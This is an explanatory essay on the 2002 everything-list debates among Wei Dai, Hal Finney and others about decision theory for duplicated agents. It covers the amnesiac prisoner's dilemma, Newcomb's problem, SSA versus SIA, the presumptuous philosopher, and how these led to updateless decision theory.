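Both choosing 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since 10 is more than 6.5, and so is both choosing 2, since 7 is more than 6.5. If the worse television and the stereo are worth 9 together instead of 5, both entries of 6.5 become 8.5, and only the first equilibrium is left. Dai added that even when there are two equilibria, the copies can agree beforehand on the better one, or each expect the other to aim for it.

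Dai's message of 15 July is confusing because he twice wrote "option 2" where he meant "option 1". Finney worked out one of the mistakes but still thought that option 2 gave the better equilibrium. Dai corrected both mistakes on 17 July.

A simpler change solves most of the problem that Dai credited game theory with solving. The June calculation multiplied each probability by the value of one copy's reward, which forced the values to be additive. If you multiply by the value of the whole result instead, SSA doesn't require additivity. In the pi example, someone who values the mixed pair at 18 gets ¼ × 18 four times, for a total of 18, as long as all the copies guess the number they see. Game theory then addresses whether you can rely on the other copies to do the same.

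Finney also asked why the copies should care what the original wins, since they don't get to watch the television, and whether the reason was a sort of brotherly fondness. Dai said yes, and predicted that if copying becomes possible, evolution will favour people who care a great deal about their copies. Marchal objected on 22 July that this confuses the first-person and third-person points of view. An observer sees that someone who looks like you has won a television, but in your own experience you have been through a copying machine and won nothing. The objection would be serious if people could rationally care only about their own future experiences, but people who write wills already care about more than that. Dai had also switched to prizes in June because the argument didn't depend on experiences.

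### Prisoners with amnesia

Considering yourself to be both copies gives the right answer in the television game, because you compare 10 with 7 and choose option 1. But by July Dai had decided that the method fails when the players want different things, and gave the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. The prison sentences are the same as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but the two players, A and B, have temporarily forgotten which of them they are. A player who considers themselves to be both A and B compares one year each with five years each, and cooperates.

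Dai found this counterintuitive. If you expect the other player to cooperate, then under SSA you are equally likely to be A or B, but either way you get a year if you cooperate and three months if you defect. So mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

Finney didn't see the point of the amnesia, since the two players are in the same position with or without it. Dai replied that amnesia shouldn't make any difference, and that the problem with considering yourself to be both players is that it does. Someone who reasoned that way would cooperate until they remembered their name and then defect, although the name doesn't affect anybody's sentence.

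This is a good argument against treating uncertainty about who you are as if it gave you control over other people, since two strangers with amnesia can still make different choices. The argument doesn't cover the case where the other player is bound to choose as you do.

Finney suspected that the choice between evidential and causal decision theory might matter in the prisoner's dilemma. An evidential reasoner could say that your own cooperation makes the other player's more likely, an argument Finney identified with Douglas Hofstadter's "super-rationality". A causal reasoner would defect. Dai thought these were separate issues, because evidential and causal theories are about a single agent and the prisoner's dilemma has two.

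He also asked whether someone should commit beforehand to cooperating if they know that a machine will copy them and that the copies will then play the prisoner's dilemma. Dai said that they should, if they can make the commitment binding and the copies won't care about each other. Before the copying, the person has a reason to want the copies to cooperate, even if each copy will later have a reason to defect.

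### Copies that cannot choose differently

Later on 17 July Finney made the most important objection in the thread. Suppose A and B are deterministic programs that get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, and the machine copies the generator's state too. A and B then carry out exactly the same steps. To find an equilibrium, you have to ask what would happen if you changed your choice while the other player kept theirs, but that is physically impossible here because the other player must make the same choice as you.

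Only two of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are then possible, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the television game, the entries of 6.5 disappear from the table, leaving 10 and 7. The copies can therefore no longer get stuck in the worse equilibrium, and they don't need to agree on anything beforehand.

Finney used the same idea to revisit Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you not to take an open box containing $1,000. On 12 July Finney had described himself as "a take-one-box guy", but admitted that Joyce made a pretty good case for taking both. He now suggested that the subject might be a deterministic program, which the predictor runs until it chooses, then rewinds to the beginning, fills the boxes accordingly and runs the program again. Because the program is deterministic, it makes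 the same choice the second time, so the prediction is always right.

The subject can't tell which run it is in. Finney reasoned that there is a 50% chance that it is in the first run, in which case its choice causes the predictor to fill the closed box or leave it empty. That might persuade even a causal decision theorist to take one box.

On 18 July Dai agreed that players who are identical deterministic computations don't need game theory, and that you should consider yourself to be both of them. Dai thought Finney hadn't gone far enough, and that the subject should think of itself as both runs, so that its choice affects the closed box with probability 1, not ½. Dai asked how you would otherwise calculate the expected payoff of taking one box.

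You can calculate the difference in payoff between the two choices. Suppose the subject in the first run cares about the money that the second run will receive. Taking one box rather than two adds $1,000,000 to the eventual payment if this is the first run, and costs $1,000 if it is the second. The average gain is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so you should take one box. The payoff of each choice is harder to calculate because it depends on what the other run does. On Finney's approach, you have to treat the other run's choice as a separate unknown, although it is certain to match your own. On Dai's approach, you only have to compare $1,000,000 with $1,000.

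The two approaches agree here but can differ. In the television game with the original numbers, a copy that thinks it has a 50% chance of being A, and expects the other copy to choose 2, will also choose 2 and get 7, while a copy that considers itself to be both will choose 1 and get 10.

Dai's concession applied only to copies that are deterministic and have no independent source of random numbers. The July analysis had assumed neither, and the prisoners with amnesia were different people. Independent randomness matters because, if the original wins a prize only when A and B make different choices, two identical programs will always lose, while two copies that can each toss a coin will win half the time.

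Finney's objection also fits a view he had been considering for years. In November 1998 he argued that if there are a hundred identical copies of you and someone kills fifty, you are still alive, because there was only ever one consciousness running on a hundred brains. On 8 July 2002 he assumed, for the sake of discussion, that one mind spans all its instances and that there is no fact about which of them you are now. Marchal suggested that you might be experiencing all of them at once, and asked whether Finney really believed this.

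If this view is true, SSA can't mean that you are one of the identical copies but don't know which. It also seems to conflict with Finney's claim in June that separate experiences must add up. If identical instances make up one mind, it isn't obvious that two identical E1s are worth twice as much as one. Finney had set this problem aside when he introduced E1′.

### Back to the four copies

Nobody applied the July conclusions to the pi example, where they don't quite fit. The four copies start out as the same program, with the same rule for choosing, but two see a 0 and two see a 1. If you see a 0, the other copy that sees a 0 must guess as you do, but the two that see a 1 might not.

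Dai compared two rules, guessing the number you see and guessing the opposite. A deterministic program could also always guess 0 or always guess 1. Under either constant rule, all four copies are right or all four are wrong, with equal probability. Suppose you like variety, so that the mixed pair is worth 18 and the identical pair 15, while receiving four rewards is worth 24 and receiving no rewards is worth 0. Always guessing the same digit then has an expected utility of 12.

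Suppose that you see a 0 and expect the copies that see a 1 to guess 0. If you guess 1, the result is two E1s, worth 15. If you guess 0, every copy guesses 0, and the expected utility falls to 12. So you guess 1, although everyone could have had 18. Finney's argument doesn't prevent this, because it links you only to the copy that sees the same number.

You avoid it by choosing the whole rule at once, as A1 does in Dai's June example when it picks a strategy before the other copies exist. A1 can see that guessing the displayed number leads to the mixed pair and guessing the opposite leads to the identical pair. If you prefer variety, you should choose the mixed pair, as Dai first said, without needing to work out the probability of being any particular copy. Dai returned to such choices in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats a decision as a choice of what a program returns for a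 given input.

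## A decision theory for many universes, and the presumptuous philosopher

The copies in the June and July examples knew what kind of world they were in. In August, Dai tried to write down a decision method for someone who doesn't know which universe they are in, which of their instances they are, or even which mathematical statements are true.

The method depends on this ignorance of mathematics. If every logically consistent universe exists, what happens in each is a matter of logic, like the digits of pi. Someone who knew every logical truth would already know what each of their instances does, so asking "What if I chose differently?" would mean supposing a contradiction. Dai concluded that a decision theory for such a multiverse has to assume that the agent is not logically omniscient.

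Another subscriber, Hal Ruhl, had raised a more sweeping objection on 17 April, the day Dai posted the two papers on decision theory. Ruhl found it "impossible to support the concept of a decision". In Ruhl's picture, a universe either computes its next state from the current one or takes in information from a random source outside it, and nobody selects anything either way. But a chess program picks a move by comparing what would follow from each one, even though its code already determines the choice. The comparison is useful because the program hasn't finished computing, and Dai's agent is in the same position.

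### What the reading contributed

Lipman's paper showed how to describe such an agent. It starts from the agent's preferences and derives the set of situations that the agent treats as possible, some of which may be logically impossible. If you would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 when the millionth binary digit of pi is 1, you are treating 0 and 1 as equally likely, though one of them contradicts arithmetic.

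Deutsch's paper was relevant because it dealt with the weights of branches in many-worlds physics. He asked what someone about to branch should prefer, and argued that a rational person must bet according to the usual quantum probabilities. If he was right, the rules of rational choice would fix the weights, and people could not choose them as they liked.

David Wallace later rebuilt Deutsch's argument around the symmetry between branches, but symmetry alone is not enough, as Finney showed with an example in January 2003. A coin toss will split you into two branches, and you can decide beforehand which fruit you get in each. You slightly prefer apples to oranges, but you also like variety. You may be indifferent between an apple on heads with an orange on tails and the reverse, as the symmetry requires, and still prefer either arrangement to an apple in both branches. No weighting of the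 branches can reproduce that preference, because an apple is the better fruit in each. Deutsch therefore also has to assume that the ordinary axioms of decision theory apply across branches, which is what Dai and Finney had been arguing about in June.

The idea of causality came from Joyce's book. On 2 July Dai defined being inside a universe as being able to affect it through decisions and actions. This definition raises the question of what an action would change.

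Hal Finney used the book to explain a paradox from Bostrom's thesis. Adam wants a deer to walk past, so he resolves to have children with Eve only if no deer comes. The whole human race would descend from those children, and a random human would be very unlikely to be Adam. Reasoning from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Adam concludes that the children are improbable and that a deer will probably come. Finney saw this as another version of Newcomb's problem, because the plan gives Adam evidence that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to. Finney also hoped that Joyce's axioms might limit what a rational person can prefer for their duplicates, but after reading about a hundred pages he had not found much connection.

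### The framework of 11 August

Dai tests a strategy by first assuming that every instance of you follows it, then asking whether you would do better if just one instance, the one you happen to be, followed a different strategy. The table gives Dai's symbols, with July's television and stereo game as an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the television game, when testing option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The available strategies; a is the one under test and a′ is any strategy compared with it | Options 1 and 2 |
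| S | Full descriptions of the multiverse, of which exactly one is true; others may be inconsistent | The possible sets of prizes |
| P(s) | Your probability that description s is true, assuming all your instances choose a | 1 for a good television and a stereo |
| M_s | The observer-moments you might be at if s is true | Copy A and copy B |
| Pm_s(m) | Your probability of being at observer-moment m if s is true | ½ for each copy |
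| c(m, a′) | A consequence function, which gives the description s′ that would be true if only m switched to a′, and your place m′ in it | If A switches, a worse television and a stereo; if B switches, two good televisions |
| Pc_s(c) | Your probability that c is the right consequence function if s is true | 1 |
| u_s(m) | The utility of s being true if you are at m | 10 for the first set of prizes, 5 if A switches, 8 if B switches |

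The expected utility of a′ is the sum over all the descriptions, observer-moments and consequence functions:

EU(a′) = Σ u_s′(m′) × Pc_s(c) × Pm_s(m) × P(s)

Here s′ is the description that c gives if m switches to a′, and m′ is your place in it.

Strategy a is an equilibrium if no a′ has a higher expected utility than a. In the television game, option 1 gets 10 and switching from it gets ½ × 5 + ½ × 8 = 6.5. Option 2 gets 7 and switching from it also gets 6.5. Both options are therefore equilibria, as in July.

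The utility function applies to a complete description of the multiverse, including the parts you will never see. Dai had asked for such a function in April, in the discussion of Hutter's model.

In Newcomb's problem, whether a choice passes the test depends on which observer-moments you might be at. If you are certainly standing in front of the boxes, one-boxing fails, because switching to both boxes adds $1,000 and can't change what is in the closed one. Two-boxing passes, as Joyce would expect. But suppose the predictor works by running you once beforehand, as Finney had proposed, and you are equally likely to be in either run and care about the final payment in both. If both runs take two boxes, the payment is $1,000. If only the first run switches to one box, the closed box is full and the second run collects $1,001,000. If only the second switches, it collects nothing. Switching therefore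 pays $500,500 on average, so two-boxing fails. One-boxing passes because it pays $1,000,000, while switching from it to two-boxing in one run also pays $500,500 on average.

This gives Finney's answer by a method that Dai had already rejected for such cases. The two runs are the same deterministic program, so one can't switch without the other. Dai had agreed in July that identical programs should consider themselves to be all of their instances, but the August test changes one observer-moment's choice and holds the rest fixed, so the worse equilibrium passes in the television game even when the copies are identical. One fix would be to count identical programs as a single observer-moment, so that a switch changes the choices of all of them. Only option 1 would then pass in the television game.

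Dai also noticed that you can trade the probability of being at an observer-moment against the utility you assign there. If you lower your probability of being copy A from ½ to ¼ and double the utilities at A, then raise your probability of being B from ½ to ¾ and multiply the utilities at B by ⅔, every expected utility stays the same. Nobody could tell from your choices which set of probabilities and utilities is yours. You could rule this out by requiring an outcome to have the same utility wherever you are in it. That would be reasonable for the copies choosing prizes, but not for the prisoners with amnesia, who each want a short sentence for themselves.

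Dai called the scheme a framework because so much was missing. A full description of the multiverse would seem to require an infinite string, so Dai suggested using finite descriptions of the parts that matter to the decision. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposed, then P has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody can hope to prove or disprove. People already do this informally (computer scientists bet on whether P equals NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly), but Dai knew of no method for doing it optimally. He also didn't know how to derive the probabilities of consequence functions. List members were still arguing about Pm, including whether running an experience twice doubles its measure and whether running it on a bigger computer increases that measure. Because of the trade-off, nobody could settle those questions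 without also discussing utility.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is one way to set such probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would exist if it were true. In 1999 Dai had described a case to Bostrom in which a machine computes a remote digit of pi and creates ten people if it is even, or one person if it is odd. If you are one of these people, SIA makes the odds ten to one that the digit is even. Dai chose a digit of pi instead of a coin to avoid saying what makes a coin toss fair.

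Adam's reasoning fails under SIA. SSA makes a populous future less probable because Adam would be such an unusual member of it, but SIA makes that future more probable by the same factor because it has so many more observers, so the two effects cancel. The doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity will probably not last long, fails under SIA for the same reason.

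Bostrom's thought experiment shows another consequence of SIA. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, T1 and T2, which look equally plausible. T1 implies that a trillion trillion observers exist (10^24), and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, T2 is already a trillion times more likely to be true than T1.

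Suppose they run the experiment anyway and the result favours T1. If the experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the wrong answer, the philosopher will still prefer T2 at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

Philosophers disagreed about how damaging this is. In a 2002 paper, Ken Olum adopted SIA to avoid both Adam's reasoning and the doomsday argument, and accepted the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, examined several arguments for SIA and judged each flawed or at best inconclusive. The dispute is still open, and anyone who rejects SIA to avoid the trillion-to-one odds needs another answer to Adam.

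On 13 August Dai turned the thought experiment into a decision problem. One possible multiverse contains a single universe, W1, in which T1 is true. The other contains W2, which consists of a trillion identical copies of a region with the same history as W1 up to the time of the experiment. You decide whether to run the experiment, and you pay the costs yourself. The experiment costs $1, which each copy of you pays in W2. If you skip it and assume T2, you lose nothing in W2, but in W1 you lose $x, which could represent money wasted on trying to contact copies who don't exist.

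Dai analysed this in two ways. The first treats you as either the person in W1 or all trillion people in W2. Write L(1) for how bad it is for you to lose $1, L(x) for how bad it is to lose $x, and L(all) for how bad it is for all trillion copies to lose $1 each. The number of copies is already included in L(all), so Dai saw no reason to count it again in the probability, and set the chance of W1 at ½. Running the experiment is then exactly as bad as skipping it if

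½ L(1) + ½ L(all) = ½ L(x), or L(x) = L(1) + L(all).

The second way treats you as one person, who has a probability q of being in W1. You lose $1 if you run the experiment, wherever you are, so you are indifferent if L(1) = q × L(x). For the two analyses to agree,

q = L(1) / (L(1) + L(all)).

If a trillion copies each losing $1 is a trillion times as bad as one person losing $1, then q is one in a trillion and one, the value SIA gives. If it is no worse than one person losing $1, then q is ½. If it is nine times as bad, q is 10%. Dai thought a rational person could choose any ratio from 1 to a trillion, depending on how they valued identical copies. He concluded that q is a value judgement too, and that no principle of reasoning, including SIA, could settle it for everyone.

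Dai also used this to explain why the philosopher seems not to deserve a Nobel Prize. He suggested that most people don't believe it is anywhere near a trillion times worse for a trillion copies to lose a dollar each than for one to lose a dollar. This explanation isn't convincing, because Bostrom never said the extra observers were identical. If they were a trillion different people, most of us would agree that their losses add up, but the philosopher would seem just as presumptuous.

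Dai then admitted to having "cheated a bit", because the second analysis had assumed that losing $1 is equally bad for you under either theory. Without that assumption, you can fix q first and then calculate how bad the loss has to be for one copy under T2, which is q/(1 − q) × L(all). If q is ½, one copy losing a dollar would be as bad as losing the whole trillion, which Dai considered "completely unintuitive". Under SIA, one copy's loss would be a trillionth as bad as L(all), which makes sense, but if W2 contained infinitely many copies, q and the badness of the loss would both be zero. The remaining option was to treat q as a value judgement, which Dai called "somewhat unsatisfactory" but perhaps the best available solution.

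He seems to have dismissed ½ too quickly. If the trillion copies must all choose alike, choosing the experiment means they all pay, and the framework Dai had posted two days earlier assigns utility to the whole multiverse. Each copy should therefore count the entire loss, L(all), weighted by the small chance of being that copy. Summing over the trillion copies gives ½ L(1) + ½ L(all), as in the first analysis. You can therefore keep equal odds on the two theories without claiming that losing a single dollar is a catastrophe.

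### Later work

In January 2003 the list again discussed whether believing in other branches should change how people act. Dai argued that rationality permits "global optimization", which takes other branches into account. On this view, someone who cares only about their own branch is a special case, with a utility function that ignores the rest.

May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, replied that Joyce's theory rules this out, since branches cannot affect one another in many-worlds physics. Suppose Alice takes a worse prize in the hope that Alices elsewhere will do the same and make the multiverse more varied. May saw this as choosing an action because it would be good news, even though it would not cause the outcome hoped for. He also asked for an experimental prediction that would distinguish many-worlds from other interpretations.

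May's causal objection is a good one if each Alice chooses after the branches have separated. It doesn't apply to Finney's fruit example, where you choose before the coin toss and your choice causes what happens in both branches. The demand for a new prediction is irrelevant because the dispute was about what to prefer if many-worlds physics is true.

Dai had taken a stronger position on anthropic reasoning in the 2001 thread about an unconscious oracle. Mallah had distinguished decision theory, which tells you how to get what you want, from anthropic reasoning, which you use to find something out. Dai replied that "Anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory", because you might as well believe anything if your beliefs don't affect your actions.

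Dai (2007) turned this into an explicit argument in September 2007. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he explained why he had stopped combining the universal prior with the "absolute" self-sampling assumption (ASSA), which treats your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces the combination to a message Dai wrote in January 1999.

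In Dai's new example, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You then have to say whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, the scientist will support your family. All the copies run the same deterministic program, so they give the same answer. Counting one universe for each face of the die, 91 of your 100 instances are in the universe where the die landed on 0, so ASSA gives that result a probability of 91%. But answering "no" supports your family in nine universes, while answering "yes" does so in only one. Dai would answer "no", and asked why anyone should bother calculating a probability they are going to ignore.

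Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that this depends on the family not being copied along with you. If it were, "yes" would help 91 families and "no" only nine. Finney suggested letting the copies run for a few days, until they had become 91 different people. You would then have a compelling reason to think you were probably in the larger group, yet you would still answer "no" for your family's sake. Finney thought this suggested that the example was flawed, since you would be ignoring the probability even where it seems right.

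Finney's version does show that the example can't refute a belief. You can accept the 91% and still answer "no" if you divide the credit for helping one family among the 91 copies. A "yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 to each copy, against 0.09 for a "no". As in the two analyses of 2002, you can count the copies in either the probability or the value of the result, but not both.

In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) described the abandoned view as a stepping stone towards a more general kind of rationality, which "looks very alien to us". He worried that someone might program the old view into an AI, which could then never accept evidence of anything non-computable.

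Exactly seven years after the post on SIA, Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. The approach became known as updateless decision theory. You imagine yourself as a program with source code S, whose memories and sensory data form a string X, and choose its output, Y. You ask what would follow if S returned Y whenever it received X, instead of using X to work out which instance you probably are. All instances with the same code and input return the same output, so you no longer need a probability of being a particular one, and the conflict between the August test and the July concession disappears. Dai credited ideas from the forum "along with a few of my own", so the similarity to the 2002 framework doesn't establish how much came from the list.

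The first version could still fail to coordinate copies that receive different inputs. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, get a reward only if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If each works out the best output for its own number separately, both may choose A. In a February 2010 post, listed in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* as the source of "UDT 1.1", the program chooses an output for every possible input at once, so it can assign A to copy 1 and B to copy 2.

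Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford, took a similar approach to the Sleeping Beauty problem in *anthropic decision theory tech report*. Researchers toss a coin while Beauty sleeps, then wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether she should put the chance of heads at ½ or ⅓ when she wakes. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because she will win twice on tails and lose only once on heads. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay no more than 50 cents. So you can predict what she will do from her goals without settling the probability. Armstrong extended the approach to agents who aren't identical. He claimed that following it brings certain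 gains, but not that it is the ideal decision theory.

The idea that people may choose how much weight to give their copies has also reappeared. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a later forum essay, begins with the decision to carry an umbrella, which helps some versions of you in the multiverse and hurts others. It denies that there is an objective fact about which versions are more real, and treats the choice of which ones to help as a personal value judgement. In 2010 Dai thought that someone might reasonably act mostly for the copy in the original world and give little weight to copies in simulations, but about fifteen years later he considered the two roughly equally important.
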